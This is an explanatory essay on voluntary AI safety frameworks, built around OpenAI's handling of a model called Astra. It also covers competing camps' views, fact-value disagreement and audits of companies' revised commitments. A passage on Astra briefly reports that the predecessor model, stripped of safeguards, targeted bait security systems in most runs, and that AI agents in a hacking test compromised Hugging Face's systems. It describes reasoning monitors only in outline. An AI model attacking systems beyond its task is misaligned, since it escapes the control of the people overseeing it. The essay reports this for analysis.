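# Facts and values in the dispute over voluntary AI safety frameworks

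## Voluntary safety frameworks and the four camps that judge them

A voluntary safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states, without being legally required to, which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and seven other companies have followed. Several of these companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The frameworks mostly address catastrophic harms, meaning mass death or the loss of human control over AI.

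People disagree sharply about these frameworks, and how much they worry about AI only partly explains why. Some of the harshest critics fear catastrophe more than the companies do, while others think the talk of catastrophe is itself the problem. Following one framework through one case can help show what they are arguing about.

### How a framework works

The core rule of a framework is that if a model turns out to be capable of something dangerous, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good example because it was the first model to reach the company's top danger level.

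OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes existing kinds of attack significantly easier, while a Critical model opens up a kind of attack with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, with no human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only the goal.

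No single test matches that wording, so OpenAI uses proxies. It first runs automated tests, each with a score set in advance as a warning sign, and human experts can then investigate further. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker might get around the refusals. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. Considering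 all the evidence together, as its framework allows, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

A High model needs safeguards before release, but a Critical model also needs them during development, since it could do damage from inside the company. OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking actions that nobody had authorised. To prevent misuse, it trained the model to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on a set of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its rules), compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first. To prevent unauthorised actions, it added monitors that check the model's reasoning and stop suspicious activity. In one test, it gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. Sol, without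 its normal safeguards, targeted those systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra did so in none.

OpenAI employees and board members decide whether all this is enough. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) normally gives the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. Outsiders may test or comment, but neither company's framework gives a regulator a veto.

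OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September. It is hard to say how much the framework contributed to the weeks of delay before that. On 7 August, in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical and would slow development, as its framework required. But it had also paused some training for two weeks because AI agents taking a hacking test had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards, whereas OpenAI describes delaying parts of the work and continuing smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on 18 August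 that a new version of the framework was under way. In 2025 OpenAI had said it expected to make such an update before any of its models became Critical. A sympathetic reader may conclude that the framework delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, and a suspicious one that OpenAI wrote its own rules and judged its own compliance with them.

An escape clause also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. To use the clause, OpenAI must judge that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

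### From one policy to twelve

The idea came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Then called ARC Evals, it helped Anthropic write the first policy, which Anthropic (2026) dates to 19 September 2023. OpenAI published a trial version of its own policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed within months.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the practice an international pledge by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to specify the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it (*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks published by December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI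 and NVIDIA.

The frameworks differ more than their shared label suggests. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The frameworks also change over time. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite dropped its commitment to pause when safeguards lag behind capabilities.

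Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on the frameworks, so "voluntary" no longer fully describes them. OpenAI (2026) now keeps a separate document for its legal duties and treats the voluntary one as its foundation. Still, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, found that most efforts to manage AI risk remained voluntary.

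### What the frameworks leave out

The companies explicitly chose to focus on catastrophe. OpenAI sets the threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It closely tracks a risk only if the risk reaches that threshold and meets four other criteria: there is a plausible route to the harm, the company can measure the relevant capability, existing tools could not produce the harm, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

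Most present harms, meaning those that AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, labour exploitation and surveillance, would probably not pass the filter. A hiring system that marks down women, for example, would probably be excluded because employers discriminated long before AI, the damage builds up one applicant at a time, and a court can order a remedy, although none of this makes the harm small.

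Persuasion, one of the tracked risks in the first version of OpenAI's framework, shows how the filter works. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and often needed answers from society as a whole, and that it would handle it through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes its framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity, but it includes harmful manipulation.

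Anthropic, too, leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects. The usual defence of this limited scope is that developers have other policies for everyday harms. *Scaling AI Safely*, an early 2024 assessment from the Federation of American Scientists, treats the scope as an important but tolerable limitation for this reason. However, METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA both list unlawful discrimination among the risks their frameworks cover.

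### Four verdicts

Developers argue that nobody could have known in 2023 what a 2026 model would do, so a law written then might have fixed the wrong tests in place for years, whereas a company can rewrite a failed rule within months. Anthropic wants rules that are "proportional, iterative, and exportable". In its post on the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped that staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launch, that rivals would copy the policy, and that governments could later turn the tested version into law. It claims some success on each count. To meet its own standard on chemical and biological weapons, it built classifiers, programs that block dangerous questions and answers, and it had the full set of protections running by May 2025. It also concedes that its thresholds proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass the quick biology tests, so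 the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high.

Safety advocates, whose chief concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, disagree about the frameworks. Some see a useful first step, because staff, critics and eventually a legislature can hold a company to a threshold it has put in writing. Williams and Freund lean this way in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research group. They worry about weakened promises but prefer candour about limits to promises that a company won't keep. Other advocates think the frameworks offer false comfort. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They found commitments so vague that an outsider could hardly predict what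 a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The blog AI Lab Watch was blunter in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calling a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk "super vague" and compatible with any level of danger. If that is right, a framework forbids almost nothing while reassuring legislators who might otherwise have imposed rules. This second effect is called forestalling, in which voluntary action by companies makes binding law less likely or weaker. Even the Federation of American Scientists, which called the frameworks "net-positive", warned of it.

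Accelerationists hold that faster AI development is a large good and that restraint needs strong justification. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made their case in two 2023 essays, though he was criticizing regulation and safety campaigning in general, not the frameworks. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* argues that any slowing of AI leads to deaths, because cures that AI would have found come late or never. On this view, a framework accepts a certain loss to guard against a speculative one. Astra gives this complaint some support. OpenAI itself warned that the new checks would sometimes block legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems, and Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. *Why AI Will Save the World* argues that some executives who ask for AI rules stand to profit from a cartel that the state protects from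 start-ups and open-source projects. A rich company's voluntary framework could similarly become a condition of entry for everyone else if legislators copy it.

AI ethics critics care most about present harms and the power of AI companies. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues set out this position in March 2023, in reply to an open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models. They wrote that harm comes from what people and companies do with automated systems now, and that talk of imagined future minds draws attention away from exploited workers and the concentration of power. Applied to the frameworks, the argument is that a company picks a danger that has not happened, designs the test and announces that it has passed, and "AI safety" comes to mean this procedure. The people already hurt by the company's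 products have no part in it. *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), by the AI Now Institute and two partner groups, draws the policy conclusion that governments should enforce existing law, draw bright lines and make companies prove that their systems are not harmful, instead of relying on the companies' goodwill.

These camps are rough groupings, and many people fit more than one or none. Anthropic is a developer, but it writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant frontier developers, which is close to what many safety advocates want. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor fit none of the camps. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and doubt scenarios of runaway superintelligence, but they want governments to build society's resilience rather than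 simply leave the industry alone. Both also contributed to the safety assessment by Bengio and colleagues.

Three of the questions that divide these people are factual:

- Do the frameworks change what developers do, compared with what they would have done anyway?
- Do they prepare the way for binding law, or forestall it?
- How fast are AI capabilities growing, and how long does that leave for trial and error?

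Three more would remain even if everyone agreed on the answers:

- How much should harm to people today weigh against a possible catastrophe?
- How much is speed worth, when delay has victims too?
- How much power over such decisions should anyone leave with private companies, even companies that have so far behaved well?

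## How to tell a factual disagreement from a value disagreement

Two people who disagree about a safety framework can find out why by imagining a change in their factual beliefs and then, separately, in their values. Suppose a safety advocate opposes a framework because she believes it forestalls a law. She first imagines learning that it doesn't, while keeping her values the same. If she would then support the framework, whether it forestalls a law is a factual crux for her, meaning a question of fact whose answer would change her verdict. Next she keeps her factual beliefs the same and imagines caring about speed as much as an accelerationist does. If this alone reverses her verdict, she and the accelerationist have a value disagreement, which would remain even if they agreed on every fact. Many verdicts depend on both factual beliefs and values.

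The American philosopher Charles Stevenson built his theory of ethics on a similar distinction in the 1930s and 1940s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he separated disagreement in belief, where two beliefs cannot both be true, from disagreement in attitude, where two people's wants cannot both be satisfied. In one of his examples, a mother doesn't want her son John to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees about the dangers but wants to play anyway, so injury statistics won't resolve their disagreement. In another, a union wants higher wages and a company resists. They probably also disagree in belief, about how much the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford.

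Stevenson thought that nearly all moral disputes were mixed in this way, and that they end when the two sides' attitudes agree. The union and the company could agree on every figure and still be in dispute because they want different things. Once they want the same thing, the dispute is over, even if they still disagree about the cost of living. So two people can support the same framework while holding opposite beliefs about what it does.

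Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, use a finer sorting, with five types of premise: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations. All five turn up in arguments about frameworks:

- **Current fact:** twelve companies have published one.
- **Forecast:** AI capabilities will keep growing quickly.
- **Causal claim:** a framework makes a law less likely.
- **Definition:** a promise with an escape clause is not a commitment.
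- **Evaluation:** a private company should not make this decision.

Disagreements about current facts, forecasts and causes all count as factual here, though it may take years to learn whether a forecast was right. Disagreements about definitions are a separate kind. Two people could agree on everything OpenAI did with Astra, and on what matters, and still dispute whether it kept its promise to "halt further development", because one of them thinks slowing down counts as halting. They need to agree on what "halt" means before they argue about anything else.

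Koçak and her co-authors also ask whether settling one disagreement would resolve another. They compared statements by the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy in separate podcast interviews. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves. Four of their other differences followed from this one. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable. Some disputes about frameworks probably have the same structure. For instance, people who argue over whether a company should be free to rewrite its thresholds may actually disagree about how much time is left for trial and error.

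### Claims that mix facts and values

"Companies cannot be trusted" can express a factual claim, a value judgment, or both. Someone who says it may mean that companies will probably break their promises, which audits can help to check. She may mean that executives don't sincerely care about safety. That is also a factual claim, though it is harder to test. Stevenson counted disagreement about what someone's attitudes are as disagreement in belief. Or she may mean that no company should have this much power, however well it behaves, which is a value judgment that an audit can't settle.

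Even the claim about broken promises involves a value judgment, because people need more evidence before relying on a claim when a mistake would do more harm. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, takes this argument from the philosopher Richard Rudner, who pointed out that a manufacturer should be surer that a drug is free of toxins than that a belt buckle is sound. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey added that the certainty needed also depends on how the buckle will be used, since a faulty one is embarrassing in a classroom but possibly fatal on a mountain.

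The same reasoning applies to a company's promise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that relying on the promise brings a benefit of 1 if the company keeps it and a harm of 9 if the company breaks it. Relying on it then makes sense as long as the chance of a breach is below 10 percent, because at 10 percent the expected harm (0.1 × 9) equals the expected benefit (0.9 × 1). If the harm is 99, the chance has to be below 1 percent. Suppose two people both put the chance at 5 percent, but one puts the harm at 9 and the other at 99. The first will say that the company can be trusted, and the second will say that it can't. More evidence about the company will lead them to agree only if it moves their estimate of the chance below 1 percent or above 10 percent.

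It would help if people who disagree each stated separately how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be, but Winsberg doubts that people can do this reliably. He imagines asking an expert whether there is time to cross the road before a truck arrives. A plain "yes" combines an estimate of when the truck will arrive with a judgement about how bad it would be to get hit. Winsberg accepts that probabilities and values differ, but he thinks separating them in practice is nearly impossible, because people often just decide and would struggle to work out afterwards what combination of the two led them to their decision.

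Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, argue for a less strict standard, under which a useful separation only has to remove the blatant value statements. Values that all sides share can stay mixed in with the facts, since nobody is arguing about them.

Mazur tried this in the 1970s as a referee in a dispute over high-voltage power lines in New York State. Marino and Becker, who later wrote up the case with him, were critics of the lines, and four experts took the other side. The critics first claimed that the lines' electric and magnetic fields "can cause biological effects" in people. Nobody could refute that, because it would mean ruling out every possible effect. After the other experts objected, the critics named a particular type of line and a period of exposure "as short as five years". They predicted that people exposed in this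 way would differ from others in growth, stress, behaviour, and heart and nervous system function, and they gave examples of how to measure each. A comparison of exposed and unexposed people could now prove them wrong, although one expert complained that they could still add new measurements if the first ones showed nothing. The critics had also believed that one opposing expert thought such effects were impossible. He told Mazur that he didn't, which ended that dispute.

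Many claims about frameworks, like those in the critics' first list, are hard to test. "Frameworks can change what companies do" and "frameworks may reassure legislators" are almost impossible to refute. A testable version of "companies cannot be trusted" might be that, within two years, at least a quarter of the developers with frameworks will release a model without a safeguard that their own framework required a year earlier. The test uses the year-old requirement because a company could otherwise keep its promise by rewriting it. People would still disagree about whether a quarter is a lot, but they could find out whether it happened.

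The ethics critics' claim that catastrophic risk is a distraction also combines factual claims with a value judgement. As *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) summarises it, the claim includes an estimate (catastrophe is unlikely), a causal claim (work on it takes talent, money and attention away from present harms) and a judgement about who should come first. A person could accept that the work diverts resources and think this justified, or deny that it does and still want present harms to come first.

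Listeners easily miss the value in such claims because speakers often leave it unsaid. In the interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, 42.5 percent of the evaluative premises were implicit, compared with about 9 percent of the factual ones. The forum post *Four Types of Disagreement* suggests that speakers do this partly because arguing about something "objective" feels more comfortable than admitting that two people care about different things.

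### When values shape beliefs

The sorting test depends on imagining that someone learns a new fact while her values stay the same, but in practice, people's values affect which facts they accept. *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2010) presents survey and experimental evidence for cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that suit one's values. The paper uses this tendency to explain why the public keeps disagreeing about facts on which scientists largely agree.

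Dan Kahan also worked on a more worrying idea, that people who reason well use their skill to defend their own side. He and other colleagues showed people a table of results from a study of either a skin cream or gun control. Reading the table correctly took some calculation. People who were better with numbers did better on the skin cream table, and also on the gun control table, but only when the right answer suited their politics.

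Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But skill with numbers helped about equally whether or not the answer was welcome. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 adults and found Kahan's pattern when they grouped people by their earlier attitude to the issue, but not when they grouped them by political identity. They also found that people read the data much more accurately from number lines than from tables, on both political and neutral topics.

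None of these experiments was about AI, and the participants were members of the public, so the results are only a rough guide to how specialists read evidence about frameworks. Still, a bias of about nine points is much smaller than it would be if people believed whatever suited them.

The bias may also depend on what people think a fact will be used for. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* reports that, in large samples in the United States and England, groups with opposing cultural values became less polarised over climate science when they learned about geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). The science was the same, but the usual remedies were no longer the only possible response to it. An accelerationist might similarly resist evidence that a model is dangerous if he expects it to lead to licensing, and take it more seriously if the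 proposed response is to strengthen computer defences.

It therefore helps to ask separately whether a person's verdict would change if he believed the fact, and whether good evidence would get him to believe it. If his verdict would change but good evidence wouldn't persuade him, the disagreement is still factual, but evidence will settle it slowly or not at all. Mazur ran into this problem with the power lines. Once he had a testable list, the experts who defended the lines refused to debate it in public, partly because they thought a debate would give the critics credibility. Mazur and colleagues concluded that many technical controversies are mainly about political goals, but they still thought the facts worth settling for the sake of people who have a stake in the outcome and haven't taken a side.

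Some philosophers think that evidence cannot resolve certain disagreements. Fogelin (2005), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, a reprint of a 1985 essay, observes that ordinary arguments rely on extensive background agreement. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look it up, because both trust the record book. In a deep disagreement, the underlying principles clash. The two sides may be unbiased, consistent and well informed, as when people agree on the biology of the fetus but disagree about abortion. Fogelin concludes that no rational procedure can resolve such cases.

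*The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement* (Melchior, 2024) reviews the debate that followed. Michael Lynch thinks a disagreement is deep when the two sides hold rival principles about how to find things out, and each can defend its method only by relying on that method. He agrees with Fogelin that argument can't settle such disputes. Richard Feldman is more hopeful and thinks both sides should often suspend judgement, but that wouldn't help a developer who has to decide whether to release a model. Duncan Pritchard thinks people can start from what they share and gradually change the beliefs around the disputed one. Melchior would drop the term "deep disagreement" because philosophers use it for several different things.

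The dispute about frameworks comes closest to being a deep disagreement when the question is what counts as evidence for a catastrophe that has never happened. Some safety advocates accept capability tests, forecasts and theoretical arguments, while an ethics critic may want documented harm. Asking either side to imagine learning a new fact helps little if they disagree about what would establish that fact. But on Lynch's definition, a disagreement is deep only if the two sides share no further principle that could settle it. Here they may well share one, since both would presumably give some weight to a method whose earlier predictions about AI had come true.

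### A worked example

A small model shows how facts and weights combine. All of its numbers are invented, and the camps are caricatures with fixed weights.

**Net value of a framework = Wc(q·r + d·Rc) + Wp·d·Rp − Ws(q·D + d·DL)**

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | chance that the framework changes the developer's conduct | 0.5 |
| d | its effect on the chance of a law (negative if it forestalls one) | +0.1 or −0.4 |
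| r | reduction in catastrophic harm if conduct changes | 10 |
| Rc, Rp | reductions in catastrophic and present harm from a law | 20 each |
| D, DL | costs of delay from changed conduct and from a law | 5 and 20 |
| Wc, Wp, Ws | weights on catastrophic harm, present harm and speed | differ by camp |

Present harm enters the formula only through the law, because the frameworks themselves mostly leave it out.

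If the framework makes a law slightly more likely, so that d is +0.1, then before any weighting it reduces catastrophic harm by 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 7 and present harm by 0.1 × 20 = 2. It adds 0.5 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 4.5 in delay. If instead the framework makes a law much less likely, so that d is −0.4, the figures are 5 − 8 = −3 for catastrophic harm, −8 for present harm and 2.5 − 8 = −5.5 for delay. The minus signs mean that both kinds of harm increase and that overall delay falls, because the law the framework prevents would have caused more delay than the framework does.

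Each camp then multiplies these figures by its own weights and subtracts the cost of delay:

| Camp | Weights (Wc, Wp, Ws) | d = +0.1 | d = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocate | 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 7 + 0.4 − 0.9 = **6.5** | −3 − 1.6 + 1.1 = **−3.5** |
| Ethics critic | 0.1, 1, 0.1 | 0.7 + 2 − 0.45 = **2.25** | −0.3 − 8 + 0.55 = **−7.75** |
| Accelerationist | 0.1, 0.1, 1 | 0.7 + 0.2 − 4.5 = **−3.6** | −0.3 − 0.8 + 5.5 = **4.4** |

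The effect of voluntary frameworks on the law is a factual crux for the safety advocate, the ethics critic and the accelerationist, since changing it reverses each one's verdict. If researchers proved that frameworks strongly forestall laws, the three would agree on that fact but still disagree about the framework, because the safety advocate and the ethics critic would turn against it and the accelerationist would start to support it.

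At some values of d between these two, unlikely pairs agree about the framework. At −0.175, the safety advocate scores it at +1 and the accelerationist at +0.8, while the ethics critic scores it at −3.25. The safety advocate supports it because she values the improvement in conduct more than the lost chance of a law, and the accelerationist supports it because the chance of a law has fallen. At −0.05, the ethics critic and the accelerationist both oppose it, at −0.75 and −1.2. The ethics critic objects that a law has become less likely, while the accelerationist thinks the chance of a law hasn't fallen enough to make up for the framework's own delays.

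Whether a fact is a crux also depends on the other facts. If d is +0.1, the chance that the framework changes conduct (q) doesn't affect anyone's verdict. Raising q from 0 to 1 moves the safety advocate's score from 2 to 11, the ethics critic's from 2 to 2.5 and the accelerationist's from −1.6 to −5.6. If d is −0.4, the safety advocate changes sides, but only once q passes about 0.89.

The other half of the test keeps the facts fixed and changes the weights. With d at +0.1, the accelerationist would still oppose the framework, at −1.35, if he halved his weight on speed. He would support it only if that weight fell below 0.2, a fifth of its original value. On these numbers, his disagreement with the safety advocate over the framework is mostly about values.

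### Where the model is too simple

The model separates facts from values more neatly than real people do. The accelerationist's weight of 0.1 on catastrophic harm is meant to express how much he cares about it. But many accelerationists also think catastrophe very unlikely, and this belief belongs in r and Rc. Suppose he cares about catastrophe as much as the safety advocate does, with a weight of 1, but thinks the framework and the law would prevent only a tenth as much of it, so that r is 1 and Rc is 2. His scores would be the same. Anyone who knew only his verdict could not tell whether his values or his beliefs were unusual, which is the practical difficulty Winsberg describes. The distinction matters because evidence about the danger could change his beliefs but would not change his values.

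The model also contains only one possible law, which reduces present and catastrophic harm equally. If the law dealt only with catastrophe, Rp would be 0 and the ethics critic's score would be 0.25 whatever the value of d, so forestalling would no longer be a crux for her. A real law might be weak, or might burden start-ups more than the large developers that helped to shape it. And q and d are probably connected, since legislators who see a framework change conduct could conclude either that they need not act or that a rule would work.

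Fixed weights are appropriate only if everyone is willing to trade one goal for another. Some people would not accept any added risk of extinction in exchange for speed, and others regard discrimination as a violation of rights that faster progress cannot offset. A single number also leaves out uncertainty. Someone who thinks d could be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.1 may care more about avoiding the worst case than about the average.

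Finally, the formula has no term for who makes the decision. Suppose the ethics critic objects to a private company setting the limits on its own technology, and would subtract 3 points for that, however well the company behaved. With d at +0.1, her score would fall from 2.25 to −0.75. She would then oppose the framework even though she expected it to reduce both kinds of harm.

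## What audits and tracked revisions show about developers' conduct

Outsiders seldom see the internal decisions that determine whether a framework changes what a developer does, so most of the evidence comes from documents that companies publish. Researchers have checked companies' disclosures against their promises, graded the promises, and tracked how the promises change between versions. Anthropic's policy, which has the longest history, also shows what one company did when keeping a promise began to look burdensome.

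### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments are broader than the companies' own frameworks because they cover privacy, bias and the protection of children as well as dangerous capabilities. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept these commitments.

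The research team turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, for example whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point on an indicator only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

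The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17 percent for this commitment in their summary but 22.9 percent in their results, because Palantir scores zero in the first figure and full marks in the second. With either score for Palantir, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero.

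A zero means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence that a company protected its weights. The company may still have protected them. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret.

High scores also need careful interpretation. The average for watermarking and related ways of labelling AI content was 92 percent, largely because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum for sharing information, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government itself. Every company reported its models' capabilities, and Wang and colleagues attributed this to market forces. A company that wants to sell a model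 will tell customers what it can do, even without a promise to the White House.

The six top scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed that September, by 69.0 percent to 44.6 percent. These gaps don't show that joining the Forum or signing early improved companies' conduct. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the companies signed because of how they already behaved, and signing may have changed little.

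### The wording of the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8 percent.

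These scores are low partly because the standard is high. AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that airlines and nuclear operators built up over decades. But a company that copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would score 54 percent, three times the median, so most companies could promise much more than they do. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on committing to look for kinds of risk not yet identified. G42's third-place score deserves extra caution because SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped write its framework.

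A framework's score may be a poor guide to how the company behaves. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as the leading developers. These smaller companies may have better ideas, or they may find it easy to make ambitious promises because they are under less pressure to carry them out. Meta's framework also scored 21 percent to Google DeepMind's 20 percent, whereas AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent.

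Stelling and colleagues mention some cases in which developers' conduct did not match their promises. xAI said in its framework that it would share test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A draft of xAI's framework had set specific thresholds for hacking ability. Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds in July 2025, and the final framework, published that August, omitted them. Six companies that had promised to publish a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not done so.

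These facts are useful, but they came to light because the failures were visible from outside. Outsiders can't see when a company quietly skips an internal test or runs more tests than it promised.

### How promises change between versions

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the published versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. Most of the 710 resulting entries track a commitment from the older version to the newer one, and the rest are commitments found only in the newer version.

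Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Changing "will" to "may" counts as material, but correcting grammar doesn't. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section.

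That figure leaves out 173 new commitments and all the commitments that stayed the same. If the new commitments count as changes too, weakenings make up slightly less than half of the total. Zhu's counts imply that developers weakened, removed or moved about 43 percent of the commitments in the older versions and left roughly as many unchanged. Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, but the original figure is still 70 percent without these cases.

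Zhu then asked how much a reader would learn from the developer's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. xAI published no account of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes, which fall into three groups:

- For 140 changes, the account told readers what had changed and in which direction.
- For 134, it mentioned the commitment or the general topic, but not the direction or substance of the change. A changelog might report, for example, that procedural commitments had changed.
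- For 118, it gave no indication at all.

The "silent revision rate" is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. If a vague mention counts as a failure (the strict reading), the rate is (118 + 134) / 392, or 64 percent. If it doesn't (the lenient reading), the rate is 118 / 392, or 30 percent.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
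|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

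Developers were also less likely to report weakenings than strengthenings. On the strict reading, their accounts failed to identify 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI that accelerates AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate from 2020 to 2024. It later dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu doesn't conclude that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

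Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding, with Zhu's codebook as its only instruction, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. As a check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. They largely agreed with Zhu on which changes were material, but agreed much less on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly. Agreement on that second question fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The strict rate depends on that distinction, so the lenient rate is more reliable. No human other than Zhu coded the documents independently, and the documents Anthropic's models coded included Anthropic's own policy.

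The rates also depend on the size of the unit. If a whole section of a framework counts as one unit, the strict rate falls to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. Nobody has computed the same figure for documents such as banks' risk policies or airlines' safety manuals, so it is impossible to tell whether 64 percent is unusually high.

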